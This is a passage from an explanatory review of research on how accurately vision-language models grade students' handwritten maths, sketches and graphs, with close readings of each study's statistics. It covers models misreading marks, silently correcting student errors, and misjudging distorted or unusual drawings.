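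Older language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, wrote all the solutions. Students make slips, abbreviate and skip steps in ways these models may not, so the 94% is not a reliable estimate for a real class.

### Handwritten derivations

Levine and colleagues tested newer models on photographs of 600 handwritten answers, which students in two courses at a large American university had uploaded to PrairieLearn, an open-source assessment platform. For each answer, the models decided which items in the instructor's rubric applied. The table shows how often their decisions matched the instructor's.

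| Question | Answers | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's errors that came from reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error and residual of an iterative solver | 55 | 95% | 87% | 96% | 92% |
| Steady state of a Markov process | 69 | 98% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Hessian matrix | 122 | 97% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Projection of a vector | 242 | 89% | 88% | 89% | 71% |
| Motion of a rigid body | 112 | 92% | 88% | 93% | 75% |

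The most common failure was misreading the page, often because the photograph was blurred. Levine and colleagues attribute 87% of Gemini's errors to misreading, which appears to be the plain average of the shares for the five questions. But most of the errors came from the last two questions, where the share was lower. Counting every error equally lowers the figure to about 75%, so errors of judgement were more common than the 87% implies.

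Agreement is also lower on whole answers than on single rubric items. If grading errors were independent, 89% accuracy on each of the vector question's five items would mean that only 56% of answers were graded without an error. The true share is probably higher, because one bad photograph can cause several errors at once.

The question about an iterative solver didn't specify the order of subtraction, so the rubric accepted either the expected vector or its negative. GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected the negative, while the other two models handled it consistently. This was the only case in which judgement caused more errors than reading.

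### Finding planted errors

*Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether models notice mistakes. Its benchmark, FERMAT, contains 2,244 solutions to school maths problems. GPT-4o altered correct solutions, for example by swapping digits, misusing a formula or changing a unit, and the researchers checked the changes. In 340 cases the change was harmless, such as a renamed variable. A group of 43 people copied the altered solutions by hand and photographed them.

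The nine models, all from 2024, were bad at noticing errors. Nath and colleagues measured this by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a model flagged and the share of sound solutions that it passed. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.65 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.63. Combined with the plain accuracy figures, these scores imply that GPT-4o failed mainly by missing errors, since it flagged only about 45% of the flawed solutions. GPT-4o mini flagged about 88% of them, but it failed mainly through false alarms, flagging nearly 80% of the sound solutions as well.

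Gemini 1.5 Pro located the error in 43% of cases but produced an acceptable corrected solution in 76%. It probably produced these solutions by solving the problem from scratch, which doesn't require finding the student's mistake. A model's ability to write a correct solution is therefore poor evidence that it can mark a wrong one. When the model transcribed the page first, it located the error in 56% of cases.

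These models are now far out of date, but newer models can still fail to read a student's mistake as written. *DiploMat* (2026) tested ten open models on 232 FERMAT solutions, each with one planted error, a wrong whole number after an equals sign. The models wrote the correct number instead of the student's wrong one in 7% to 32% of readings.

Leading commercial models did this much less often on an easier test, which used clean images of false equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533, assembled from real pen strokes. GPT-6 Luna changed the false equation into the true one in 3.4% of readings, Claude Opus 5.5 in 1.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 1.1%. For Luna and Opus, this was several times more often than would be expected from how often they ordinarily confuse digits. Sol made too few errors to make this comparison.

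### Ticks and crosses

Grading multiple choice involves reading the student's marks and then turning them into a score. Code can do the scoring, as it did for the Belgian exam, but it can't correct a misread mark. If each of four rows earns 0.25 points when right and loses 0.25 when wrong, one misread tick lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.5.

The direct evidence on how well models read marks is old. *Unchecked and Overlooked* (2025) introduced CheckboxQA, which tests models on questions about documents with checkboxes. The best model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, scored 83.2 out of 100, and GPT-4o mini scored 40.4. The smaller Qwen models, Pixtral 12B and the Gemini models scored between 43.6 and 71.9. The score measures how closely a model's answer matches the expected text, so it isn't the percentage of boxes read correctly. The test also uses forms and reports, which differ from exam pages.

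The near-perfect agreement on single-choice questions in the Saudi exam suggests that newer models can read simple marks well. But neither this result nor the much lower one from the chemistry exam distinguishes misread marks from scoring mistakes.

An optical mark reader, the scanner schools use for bubble sheets, measures how dark the paper is at fixed positions. It needs a specially printed sheet, but it doesn't guess from the question which box the student meant, and it can set aside faint or double marks for a person to check. A vision-language model can work with an ordinary exam page and might correctly interpret a crossed-out tick with a note beside it. None of these studies ran both on the same pages, so they don't show how much their error rates differ. If students already fill in a machine-readable sheet, a model would add little.

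When students answer with a letter, a language model can grade less accurately than a simple text comparison. One AMMORE question asked for the value of the 7 in 4,170,348. The correct answer was D (70,000), and the student typed "d". GPT-4o had the answer key in its prompt, but it worked out the place value itself, got 700,000 and marked the student wrong. A text comparison that ignores capitalization would have marked the answer correct. GPT-4o also rejected À in place of A, which the educators tended to accept because students were typing on phones. A text comparison would accept it too, with one more rule to treat accented letters as plain ones.

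### What computer algebra can and can't check

For formulas, a computer algebra system such as SymPy can serve as an answer key by testing whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero. A theorem prover such as Z3 can compare whole equations. To check that v = u + w implies v − u = w, it searches for numbers that satisfy the first equation but not the second. If it proves that none exist, the implication holds. The equations are equivalent if the same test also succeeds in the other direction. For the incorrect answer v = u − w, it quickly finds a counterexample, such as u = 1, w = 1 and v = 2, which satisfies v = u + w but not v = u − w.

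These tools need clean input, which students rarely provide. In *Can Large Language Models Correctly Interpret Equations with Errors?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) used language models to extract equations from 200 typed answers to one Australian Physics Olympiad question and rewrite them in a standard form. Z3 then compared the results with the examiners' versions.

Two very large open models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, achieved the best result, 88%, after comparing their equations and trying to agree. The target was 96.5% because the examiners found the remaining answers ambiguous. Thirty of the 200 answers were blank and seem to count as successes, since even the weakest model had 33 successes. Without the blank answers, the best result is about 86%. McGinness and Baumgartner tested only open models available by early 2025, so current models may do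 better.

The most common of the 24 remaining errors was inventing equations. Nine involved students who mentioned an attachment that the model didn't have. In one case, the answer was only the name and size of an image file, and both models incorrectly identified two equations of motion in it.

In another answer, the student left out brackets and wrote

S/u = (0.5S/v + w) + (0.5S/v − w)

The examiners read the student's line as 0.5S/(v + w) + 0.5S/(v − w), because the next line only made sense that way and the units required it. The models copied the line literally. The examiners wanted them to recognise what the student meant, whereas in the handwriting tests models sometimes changed what a student wrote when they should have copied it. A prompt therefore needs an instruction either to copy the work exactly or to interpret it. Copying exactly is safer as a first step because a person can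 still see what the student wrote.

### When a model improves on an exact check

Much of the evidence on exact checkers comes from research on training AI models, where software has to check huge numbers of mathematical answers. These checkers often reject correct answers because of how they are written. *TinyV* (2025) describes a checker that treats (3, ∞) and (3, +∞) as different. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a checker rejected a correct list of ten integers because the answer gave them in two groups, while OpenAI's o3 accepted it. Even Math-Verify, a more capable checker, can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers, according to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025).

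*General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a trained model accepted 78.7%. The rule-based checker even had trouble with multiple-choice answers that gave an option's text instead of its letter. Because the sample included only answers that Gemini had accepted, a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The comparison therefore does not show how often the trained model accepts wrong answers.

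When a model reviews the answers that an exact check rejected, it can add more errors than it fixes by accepting wrong answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right, and the exact check accepts 57 of them and no wrong ones. The model then reviews the 43 rejected answers and recovers all three right ones. If it also accepts 5% of the 40 wrong answers, it adds two errors while fixing three. If it accepts 10%, it adds four and makes the grading worse. At 36%, the rate at which GPT-4o accepted wrong answers to the hard algebra question, it would add about 14.

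A model is therefore most useful for answers that an exact check can't parse, such as "is 2", or for working that earns partial credit. On the harder AMMORE answers, adding GPT-4o after the rule-based methods raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93% to 95%, or about 30 more answers, with no visible increase in wrong answers accepted. When answers are handwritten, an exact check also depends on the transcription. If a model misreads a student's 37 × 9 = 533 as 37 × 9 = 333, computer algebra will mark the wrong answer correct.

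## Tests on drawings, diagrams and graphs

The best models of 2025 judged whether a sketch was correct nearly as well as people without special training, but they rejected some correct drawings that looked unusual. The chemistry and physics exams had left it unclear how well models grade graphs. In a 2026 test, a model gave full credit to a graph too damaged to interpret with confidence.

### What a drawing asks of a grader

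To grade a drawing, the grader must first identify which strokes belong to the answer, since the page may also contain a printed grid, construction lines and an abandoned first attempt. Typed algebra does not require this step. The grader must then work out how the parts of the drawing connect. In graphs, credit often depends on where a curve bends, crosses another line or runs flat, as it did for the temperature–entropy diagrams in Kortemeyer's thermodynamics exam.

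The grader also has to distinguish untidiness from error. A wobbly line is usually harmless, but a small mistake in a label can make a neat drawing wrong. *SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bar chart of exam marks. The student spaced the ticks on the vertical axis evenly but wrote 50 where 40 should have been, so equal distances stood for unequal differences in marks. The model Qwen2.5-VL 72B accepted the chart.

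### A graph whose score depends on the zero line

*Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (Zammel, Soares and colleagues, 2026) includes exercises that test graph grading. In one, the student has to draw a graph of velocity against time for a car that goes forward, stops for a few seconds and then goes backward. The rubric gives up to ten points for this one line: three for a positive velocity at the start, four for a velocity of zero that lasts for some time, and three for a negative velocity at the end.

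Suppose a student's curve starts five squares above the bottom of the grid, falls to three, stays there for a while and then falls to one. The score depends on where the student drew the zero line.

| Position of the zero line | Start | Flat part | End | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three squares up | +2, forward | 0, stopped | −2, backward | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 |
| Two squares up | +3, forward | +1, still forward | −1, backward | 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 |
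| Bottom of the grid | +5, forward | +3, still forward | +1, still forward | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 |

The curve is the same in all three rows. When the zero line is two squares up, the curve crosses zero on its way down, but only for an instant, and the rubric requires the stop to last.

GPT-6 Astra correctly graded a velocity graph like the one in the last row, giving it 3 out of 10. It explained that a flat section above zero means steady forward motion and that a falling line doesn't mean the car is going backward. On a position graph, a flat section at any height would mean the car had stopped, so a grader who recognises the shape but overlooks what the axis measures will get the physics wrong.

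Small deviations are harder to judge. If the flat part of a graph is slightly above the zero line, the student may have meant zero and drawn it badly. Zammel and colleagues put cutoffs in their rubric, such as a velocity above 0.1 for forward motion, to separate intended features from shaky drawing. But they didn't tell the models what the cutoffs were for, or what 0.1 meant on a graph without numbers.

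### Judging sketches right or wrong

SketchJudge tests models on 1,015 hand-drawn answers to 300 questions in geometry, physics, charts and flowcharts. The questions come mostly from past exams and textbooks, and 18 people drew the answers. The model decides whether each sketch is correct and, if not, names the kinds of error. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore minor distortions and judge the sketch's structure and meaning.

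Su and colleagues tested each of 16 models once with a clean reference diagram of a correct answer and once without. The table shows how often people and the two most accurate models judged sketches correctly.

| Type of drawing | Sketches | People | GPT-5, with reference | GPT-5, without | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reference | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 233 | 82% | 73% | 64% | 72% | 61% |
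| Geometry | 261 | 83% | 78% | 68% | 77% | 63% |
| Charts | 287 | 85% | 83% | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| Flowcharts | 234 | 83% | 79% | 68% | 82% | 69% |
| All | 1,015 | 83% | 78% | 70% | 78% | 67% |

About 54% of the sketches were wrong, so a model that rejected every sketch would have been 54% accurate. Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model, rejected almost all of them. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, had nearly the same accuracy but made the opposite error, accepting 81% of the wrong sketches.

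Su and colleagues conclude that even advanced models lag significantly behind humans. This is less certain for GPT-5 than for the weaker models, because three people graded only 160 of the sketches. Their average of 83% could easily be off by four or five points, about as much as their lead over GPT-5. The graders weren't experts, and experienced teachers might have done better. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the test doesn't show how well current models grade such sketches.

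Without the reference, the model has to work out the right answer as well as read the sketch. Both models lost the least accuracy on charts, perhaps because a chart question usually states the values to plot. That can't fully explain the difference, because flowchart questions can also list the steps to draw, and accuracy on flowcharts fell by about 12 points.

GPT-5 also made different kinds of mistake on different diagrams, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. It was too strict on flowcharts, rejecting 36% of the correct ones and accepting only 6% of the wrong ones. On physics diagrams it was too lenient, accepting 33% of the wrong ones and rejecting 19% of the correct ones. Telling the model to be stricter or more lenient in general wouldn't fix both problems.

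GPT-5 correctly judged 78% of the sketches on paper and 79% of those drawn with digital tools, so messy ink doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, although the two groups contain different drawings.

### Correct drawings that look different

A reference diagram usually shows only one correct answer. Of the 470 correct sketches, 377 closely followed the reference and 93 differed from it, for instance in the layout of a circuit or the method of a geometric construction. The models had instructions to compare structure and meaning instead of appearance, but GPT-5 still accepted more of the sketches that followed the reference (82%) than of those that differed (74%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, accepted 89% and 60%.

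GPT-5's gap was largest in geometry, where it accepted 80 of the 91 sketches that followed the reference and 17 of the 29 that didn't. Such a grader would put students who find their own construction at a disadvantage. The reference may have caused some of these rejections, but the unusual solutions may also have been harder to check.

### Naming the error

Each wrong sketch has one or more labels from a list of 23 error types, such as a reversed arrow in physics or a missing step in a flowchart. Su and colleagues scored each diagnosis by F1, which measures how much the grader's list of errors overlaps with the official list.

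GPT-5 averaged an F1 of 0.61 at identifying errors in sketches, and people averaged 0.66. A grader that finds one of two errors and reports no false ones scores 0.67. GPT-5 matched people on charts, with about 0.77 to their 0.76, but scored only 0.47 in physics, where people scored 0.64. Both found geometry hard, with GPT-5 at 0.46 and people at 0.49.

Across the 16 models, the easiest errors to name were those with a visible local cause, such as a wrong connection between physical elements or the wrong type of chart. Models did worse on errors that depended on the whole drawing or on what the student was trying to do, such as a poor plan for a construction or forces drawn in the wrong proportions.

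The F1 scores somewhat overstate how well graders diagnose mistakes, because they cover only wrong sketches that the grader also marked wrong. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong sketch, missing the mistake didn't lower its F1. Some labels are also close in meaning. Physics has separate labels for misunderstanding the task and misunderstanding a physical principle, so a grader could describe a mistake sensibly and still choose the wrong label.

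Su and colleagues found that asking models to compare the drawings step by step lowered accuracy for all three models they tried it on, by between 0.4 and 4.5 percentage points. They suggest that a model that misreads a sketch early may base the rest of its reasoning on that mistake.

### Models trained to score drawings

Before general vision-language models could grade drawings, researchers trained neural networks to score answers to a single question. Von Davier, Tyack and Khorramdel (2022) did this for TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science, in *Automated Scoring of Graphical Open-Ended Responses Using Artificial Neural Networks*. In one 2019 question, students drew the walls of a shed on a grid, and earned full credit for the back and sides or partial credit for the back alone.

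The researchers trained networks on 10,238 drawings and tested them on another 4,499. The best network gave the same score as the human scorers on 97.7% of the test drawings. Agreement was lowest for partial credit, at 93.2%. A simpler network tended to give more credit to drawings with more lines, including scribbles unrelated to the question.

Von Davier and colleagues calculated the 97.7% after setting aside 425 drawings that people had scored wrongly or inconsistently, often because extra lines made the right score unclear. These made up 2.8% of all the drawings, and the network scored 2.3% of the rest wrongly. However, the network correctly scored 167 of the 193 drawings that people had scored wrongly, so it hadn't simply learned to copy human mistakes. According to TIMSS, human scorers of the 2019 problem-solving tasks, which included the shed, agreed exactly on an average of 93% to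 98% of answers, depending on the grade and subject.

By 2023, TIMSS software could score many graphs from stored coordinates instead of images, because students drew them with a tool that snapped points and lines to a grid. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks that checked these scores on ten questions, such as drawing a line through a point parallel to another line. The networks classified between 99.2% and 99.97% of drawings correctly, again leaving out borderline ones, which experts reviewed. These drawings were far cleaner than a scanned exam page, and people still scored free drawings.

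Training a model on one question at a time takes many answers. TIMSS used about 20,000 for each question in 2023, but a university course may have fewer than a hundred. *Confidence-Aware Automated Assessment of Student-Drawn Scientific Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still trained a vision model for six school science questions and left uncertain scores to people.

### Trained models and vision-language models on economics graphs

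Parsaeifard, Hlosta and Bergamin (2025), in *Automated Grading of Students' Handwritten Graphs*, tested whether trained models could grade graphs with only a few examples of each grade. They used 1,174 graphs that economics students at a Swiss distance university had drawn on tablets. In one task, students had to show how the market for planks changes when people buy them to protect their windows from an approaching hurricane. They were graded only on whether they shifted the demand curve to the right.

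The trained models learned from many small grading tasks how to grade answers in a new one from a few examples. One of them, a prototypical network, converts each graph and its text into a list of numbers, averages the lists for the examples of each grade, and gives a new graph the grade whose average is closest to its own list.

In a two-way test, the models chose between two of the grades that students had received on an assignment, and in a three-way test they chose among three. The vision-language models received the same examples in their prompts. The table shows the accuracy of the best of five trained models and the best of six vision-language models in each setting.

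| Examples of each grade | Two-way, trained | Two-way, vision-language | Three-way, trained | Three-way, vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 43.9% (GPT-4.1) | 42.7% | 43.8% (GPT-4o) |
| 2 | 55.8% | 44.1% (GPT-4.1) | 41.7% | 45.6% (GPT-4o) |
| 4 | 56.9% | 53.1% (GPT-4.1) | 41.3% | 50.0% (o4-mini) |

The trained models did better than the vision-language models in every comparison on two-way grading, but only a little better than chance. On three-way grading, the vision-language models did slightly better with one example of each grade, and by a larger margin with four.

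The comparison was probably unfair to the vision-language models. The trained models could only choose among the grades in the test, so with two grades, guessing would be right half the time. But the vision-language models gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. An assignment with two criteria has four possible combinations of verdicts, including some that weren't among the grades in the test. This would explain how GPT-4.1 could score below 50% on a test with two grades, and why the vision-language models did about as well with three grades as with two.

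Neither set of results shows how often a model would be right in a real class, where some grades are much more common than others. On one assignment, 52 of the 61 graphs met both criteria, so giving everyone full credit would have been 85% accurate. One teacher supplied all the reference grades, and Parsaeifard and colleagues acknowledge that this teacher's errors and preferences could have affected the results. The study suggests that neither approach worked well on these graphs in mid-2025.

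### Answers that combine text and diagrams

Students often explain something partly in words and partly in a sketch, so the grader has to connect the two. Sil, Karnam and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are VLMs in assisting humans*, collected answers containing text, diagrams or both from six students who took a ten-question test on vectors. For each answer, people rated from 1 to 5 how well the student understood particular ideas, such as the direction of a vector. The study then compared these 895 scores with those from nine models.

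The best model, Molmo, matched the human graders' scores 40% of the time, with a root-mean-square error of 1.1 points. Random scoring would match 20% of the time. Molmo reached 40% when given a general description of each score level. Its agreement fell to 32.5% with descriptions written for the particular idea, which the human graders had used.

Gemini 2.5 Flash matched only 20% to 23% of the scores, although it judged 78% of sketches correctly in SketchJudge. Much of this difference is probably because deciding whether a diagram is right is easier than inferring how deeply a student understands vectors from one answer. Gemini also often ignored the required output format, which could have lowered its result if the scoring program couldn't read some of its answers.

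Other models failed in more basic ways. LLaVA gave only scores of 1 and 5, the two numbers used as examples of the output format. InternLM's output treated the meaning of two vectors as unclear, although a diagram in the question showed it.

These results are weak evidence about the best current models. All the models except Gemini were small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and Molmo dates from 2024. The test also included only six students, so it covers few ways of drawing and explaining vectors.

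### Full credit for a badly distorted graph

Zammel and colleagues looked for graphs that might mislead a grader. They started with correct graphs for four exercises about motion and had Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, redraw them as pencil sketches. By varying the strength of the redrawing and the amount of noise, they produced 1,196 images. GPT-5.1 then graded these images and had to award either full points or none for each criterion.

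One image was a distorted answer to the velocity exercise described earlier. The curve had broken into fragments with branches, so the car's velocity was unclear at some moments. The axes and labels were too garbled to show where zero was, so it was also unclear which parts of the curve showed forward and backward motion. GPT-5.1 nevertheless gave the answer 10 out of 10, stating that the flat section lay on the zero line.

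GPT-5.1 may have filled in expected details from the exercise, much as Mixtral gave science students credit for ideas they hadn't written down. A check by another model might not have caught the problem. In an informal follow-up, GPT-6 Astra flagged the unclear zero line but identified the broken and branching curve only after the researchers pointed it out.

The researchers also made graphs without an image generator, by gradually changing the curve from one exercise into the correct curve for another. At step k of five, they had moved the curve (k/5)ᵉ of the way, with e between 0.45 and 1.9. When e is 1, each step covers a fifth of the distance. GPT-6 Astra graded 6,000 of these cleaner images and could give partial credit.

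Some of Astra's grading was good. In one position graph, the curve rose to a narrow peak and fell again, when it should have stayed flat at the top. Astra withheld the four points for stopping because a car that turns around without pausing hasn't stopped for a few seconds. Its partial credit was sometimes harder to justify. It gave one graph 2.5 of the 3 points for acceleration because the curve bent upward only weakly compared with the rubric's cutoff, but it also wrote that the bend couldn't be measured because the axes had no numbers.

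Astra graded more carefully than GPT-5.1, but the images, instructions and scoring rules all differed, so this doesn't show that Astra is the better grader. Astra's prompt also included filenames such as "04_closer_to_target.png", which could have hinted at how good the graph was.

The distorted graph also doesn't show how often GPT-5.1 gives undeserved credit. It came from a group of images that Zammel and colleagues selected because they looked unlike the correct graph but still scored at least 60%. Calculating an error rate requires an independent grade for every image in a sample, and the researchers checked only selected examples.

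The average score doesn't show how often GPT-5.1 graded correctly. It gave the 300 distorted velocity graphs an average of 8.16 out of 10, and at least 16 of them scored below 6. If it followed the all-or-nothing rule, the only possible scores were 0, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10, so at least 132 graphs must have received full credit. Many may have deserved it, because a distortion can make a graph look very different without changing the motion it shows. Even if people graded all 300 graphs to measure the error rate, that rate would apply to images made with these generator settings and might not hold for students' drawings, which contain different mistakes.

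## Experiments that separate reading an answer from judging it

GPT-5.1 gave full marks to a badly distorted velocity graph. It may have missed the breaks in the curve, filled in the flat section that a correct answer would have, or seen the breaks and graded too generously. The grade alone doesn't show which of these happened, but changing the test can. If the model sees badly, clean images or accurate descriptions should help. If it expects correct work, its misreadings should lean towards the right answer. If its judgement is weak, it should make mistakes even with a perfect transcript.

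### Arithmetic that models could mostly read

*Seeing the Big Picture* reports two experiments from 2025. In the first, four models graded 288 handwritten answers by middle-school students in Ghana to problems on fractions, percentages and basic algebra. Each model had to report the final answer the student wrote and then judge it, so the researchers could score the two steps separately. Human graders agreed almost perfectly on the grades.

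| Model | Read the answer correctly | Graded it correctly | Errors listed as "False −" | Errors listed as "False +" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 95% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 76% | 84% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 79% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% | 77% | 20.8% | 1.7% |

Gemini graded more answers correctly than it read correctly, so it must have given the right grade to at least 6% of the answers despite misreading them. The researchers suggest that models use the mathematical context to make up for poor reading. A simpler explanation for many of these cases may be that about half the answers were wrong, and a misread wrong answer is usually still wrong. If the correct answer is 24 and the student wrote 21, a model that reads 27 will still mark it wrong.

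GPT-4.1 had the opposite problem, giving the wrong grade to at least 7% of the answers despite reading them correctly. One simple arithmetic question said that a fifth of a pipe was 3 metres long and asked for the length of the whole pipe. The student's working was wrong, but the final answer of 15 was right. GPT-4.1 reported the 15 accurately but marked it as incorrect.

The headings of the false-positive and false-negative columns are swapped. True positives and false negatives add up to all the answers that are actually positive, and this total must be the same for all four models because they graded the same answers. It ranges from 53.5% to 70.1% of answers across the models under the published headings, but is 51% for every model when the headings are exchanged.

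Even with the headings corrected, the published figures don't show whether Claude 3.5 was too lenient or too harsh. The paper's text treats a false positive as a wrong answer that the model accepted. Under that definition, 51% of the answers would be right, but the text also says that 51% were wrong. If "positive" instead meant a wrong answer, Claude 3.5's most common error, with 60 cases, was rejecting right answers.

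### Drawings with a teacher's description

The second experiment used 150 drawings by American pupils, including number lines, shapes and graphs. The same four models judged each drawing as correct or incorrect, first from the image alone and then from the image with a written description. The description covered what the pupil had drawn and where, but not whether it was correct.

| Model | Kappa, image only | Kappa, with description | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy, with description |
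|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.23 | 0.46 | 64% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 61% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.43 | 64% | 72% |

The descriptions roughly doubled kappa for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and tripled it for Claude 3.7. These models evidently missed things in the drawings that mattered for the grade. Gemini gained much less. Its published accuracy of 64% for images alone may be a misprint, because its recall is given as 0.71, and accuracy equals recall in the other rows of that table. If its accuracy was 71%, the descriptions improved it by only one percentage point.

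Two maths teachers independently rated every drawing and agreed on about 76% of them, with a kappa of 0.45. A third teacher settled the disagreements. With descriptions, the models agreed with the settled grades about as well as the two teachers agreed with each other. A model could still reach a kappa above 0.47, because a very good grader can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other, as on the GCSE benchmark.

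The researchers considered 10 to 20 of the drawings ambiguous enough for experts to disagree about. Even with descriptions, the models graded about 37 to 42 drawings wrongly, so ambiguity can explain at most about half of these errors. The others could be errors of judgement, or the descriptions may have left out something important.

The experiment also can't fully separate seeing from judging, because describing a drawing involves choosing what to mention. One task asked pupils to round 26 to the nearest ten and show their thinking on a number line. A teacher who writes that the pupil's mark is closer to 30 than to 20 has already identified the fact that decides the grade. The same annotators wrote the descriptions and graded the drawings, so they knew what to look for.

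Gemini's kappa was 0.90 on arithmetic and 0.38 on drawings, but this gap also reflects how hard the answers were to judge. Teachers agreed on nearly all the arithmetic but only three quarters of the drawings, so the drawings would have been harder to grade even for a model that read them perfectly.

### Describing correct and incorrect work

*DrawEduMath* (Baral, Lucy and colleagues, 2025), a larger project, tested how well models could identify what students had drawn. It used 2,030 images of American students' work on 188 maths problems, from the second year of school to the end of high school. Teachers described each image in enough detail for another teacher to recreate it. They also wrote 11,661 questions with answers, and language models turned the descriptions into another 44,362. The drawings in *Seeing the Big Picture* probably came from this collection, so the two projects are not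 fully independent.

The first models tested, all from 2024, did worst on questions about whether the work was correct. They also sometimes solved the problem instead of reading the student's work. For example, when asked which whole number a student had lined up with 18/6 on a number line, all four models answered 3, the value of 18/6, but the student had lined it up with 2.

Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, repeated the test with 11 models released in 2025. Three language models compared each tested model's answer with the reference answer, and the majority decided whether it was right. The tested models still did worst on questions about correctness. When the student's work contained an error, they were also worse at answering questions about content, such as how many squares the student had drawn.

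Harder problems could have caused this gap, since they lead to more mistakes and may also be harder to draw and read. Lucy and colleagues therefore compared students who had worked on the same problem, using the regression

score = a + b × (1 if the work is correct, 0 if not) + problem effect + error

The score is a model's average accuracy on content questions about one student's work, and the problem effect accounts for differences in difficulty between problems. The coefficient b is how much more accurate a model was about correct work than about incorrect work on the same problem. It was positive for all 11 models, ranging from 0.059 for GPT-5 (about six percentage points) to 0.101 for Llama 4 Scout (about ten).

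Students who make mistakes might also write less neatly or upload worse photographs. To test whether this explains models' lower accuracy on incorrect work, Lucy and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect response to each of 168 problems, and the lead author redrew all 336 with a digital pen. The redrawn versions kept the layout and the mistakes but removed smudges, blur and shaky lines. The table shows how much less accurate four models were on the incorrect responses.

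| Model | Gap on the same problem | Gap in the 336 original images | Gap in the redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 points | 8.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 points | 10.0 points | 5.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 5.9 points | 5.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.1 points | 9.2 points | 7.3 points |

The cleaner images generally raised accuracy, so some errors came from messy pages. But a gap remained for all four models, and Gemini's didn't shrink. Redrawing probably also removed some ambiguity, because the lead author consulted the teachers' descriptions whenever a drawing was unclear. Poor handwriting is therefore even less likely to explain the remaining gap.

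### Do models see what a correct student would have drawn?

Lucy and colleagues suspected that models assume the student's work is correct. To test this, they took content questions that teachers had answered for several students and examined the models' wrong answers about incorrect work. They then checked how many of those answers would have been true of most students who had solved the problem correctly. The share was 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31% for GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout, and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one case, a student had drawn 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, but the model counted nine, the number drawn by a student who had solved the problem correctly.

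These percentages cover only the models' wrong answers, not all their descriptions, and they aren't compared with chance. If a question has three plausible answers and a model picks one of the two wrong ones at random, half the time it will pick the answer that would be right if the student's work were correct. Some questions also made this mistake more likely, such as one that asked how many dots were in a student's array when the student hadn't drawn one. The result is consistent with a bias toward reading student work as correct, but doesn't establish that models have one.

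*DiploMat* provides the missing baseline for handwritten equations by estimating how often misread digits alone would turn a false equation into a true one. The estimate is based on how often each model confused one digit with another. In the main test, the expected total for ten open models was about 42 such changes, but the models made 431.

In one experiment, researchers placed the same image of a handwritten digit at the end of two equations. The digit made the first equation correct, but a different digit would have made the second correct. When transcribing the whole equation, all ten models wrote that different digit more often in the second equation than in the first, by between 2 and 29 percentage points. When the question asked only for the last digit, the difference fell to between 0 and 4 points. The models could often read the digit correctly, but wrote a different one when they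 transcribed the whole equation.

Some models contradicted themselves within a single reply. The researchers asked for the last digit first and then for the full equation. When the written digit was arithmetically wrong, up to 14% of a model's replies gave that digit on the first line and the arithmetically correct one on the second.

No model corrected more than 0.7% of the false equations it received as typed text, so the models had no general tendency to fix false equations. The arithmetic does seem to matter when a model works from an image. When the researchers blocked seven models' access to the numbers before the equals sign while each model wrote the rest of the equation, all seven became less likely to favour the arithmetically correct digit over the one in the image.

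Reading each symbol separately removed most of the corrections, but it also removed context that helps with untidy handwriting, and exact transcription of true equations fell by 24 to 85 percentage points. Telling the models to copy the equation even if it was wrong reduced corrections in all ten, but six still made them much more often than their ordinary misreadings would predict. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, a similar instruction reduced the extra errors from scrambled words in typed documents by roughly 30% to 50% in two small models, but slightly raised errors on normal text.

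These corrections are rare, but they can hide the mistake for which a student should lose marks. If a fifth of students' answers are wrong, the rates in DiploMat's main test imply that between 2 and 16 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong but look right in the transcript. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a student ended a limit calculation with 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1 mini silently corrected the sum in one of three transcriptions, which would have changed the wrong final answer to the right one. The model stopped doing this in that example after the researchers told it not to correct errors, but they found that such corrections can't be eliminated entirely.

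Models can also add steps that the student never wrote, which could earn the student a method mark. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), a benchmark for reading handwriting, documents models inserting plausible steps between lines and correcting mistakes.

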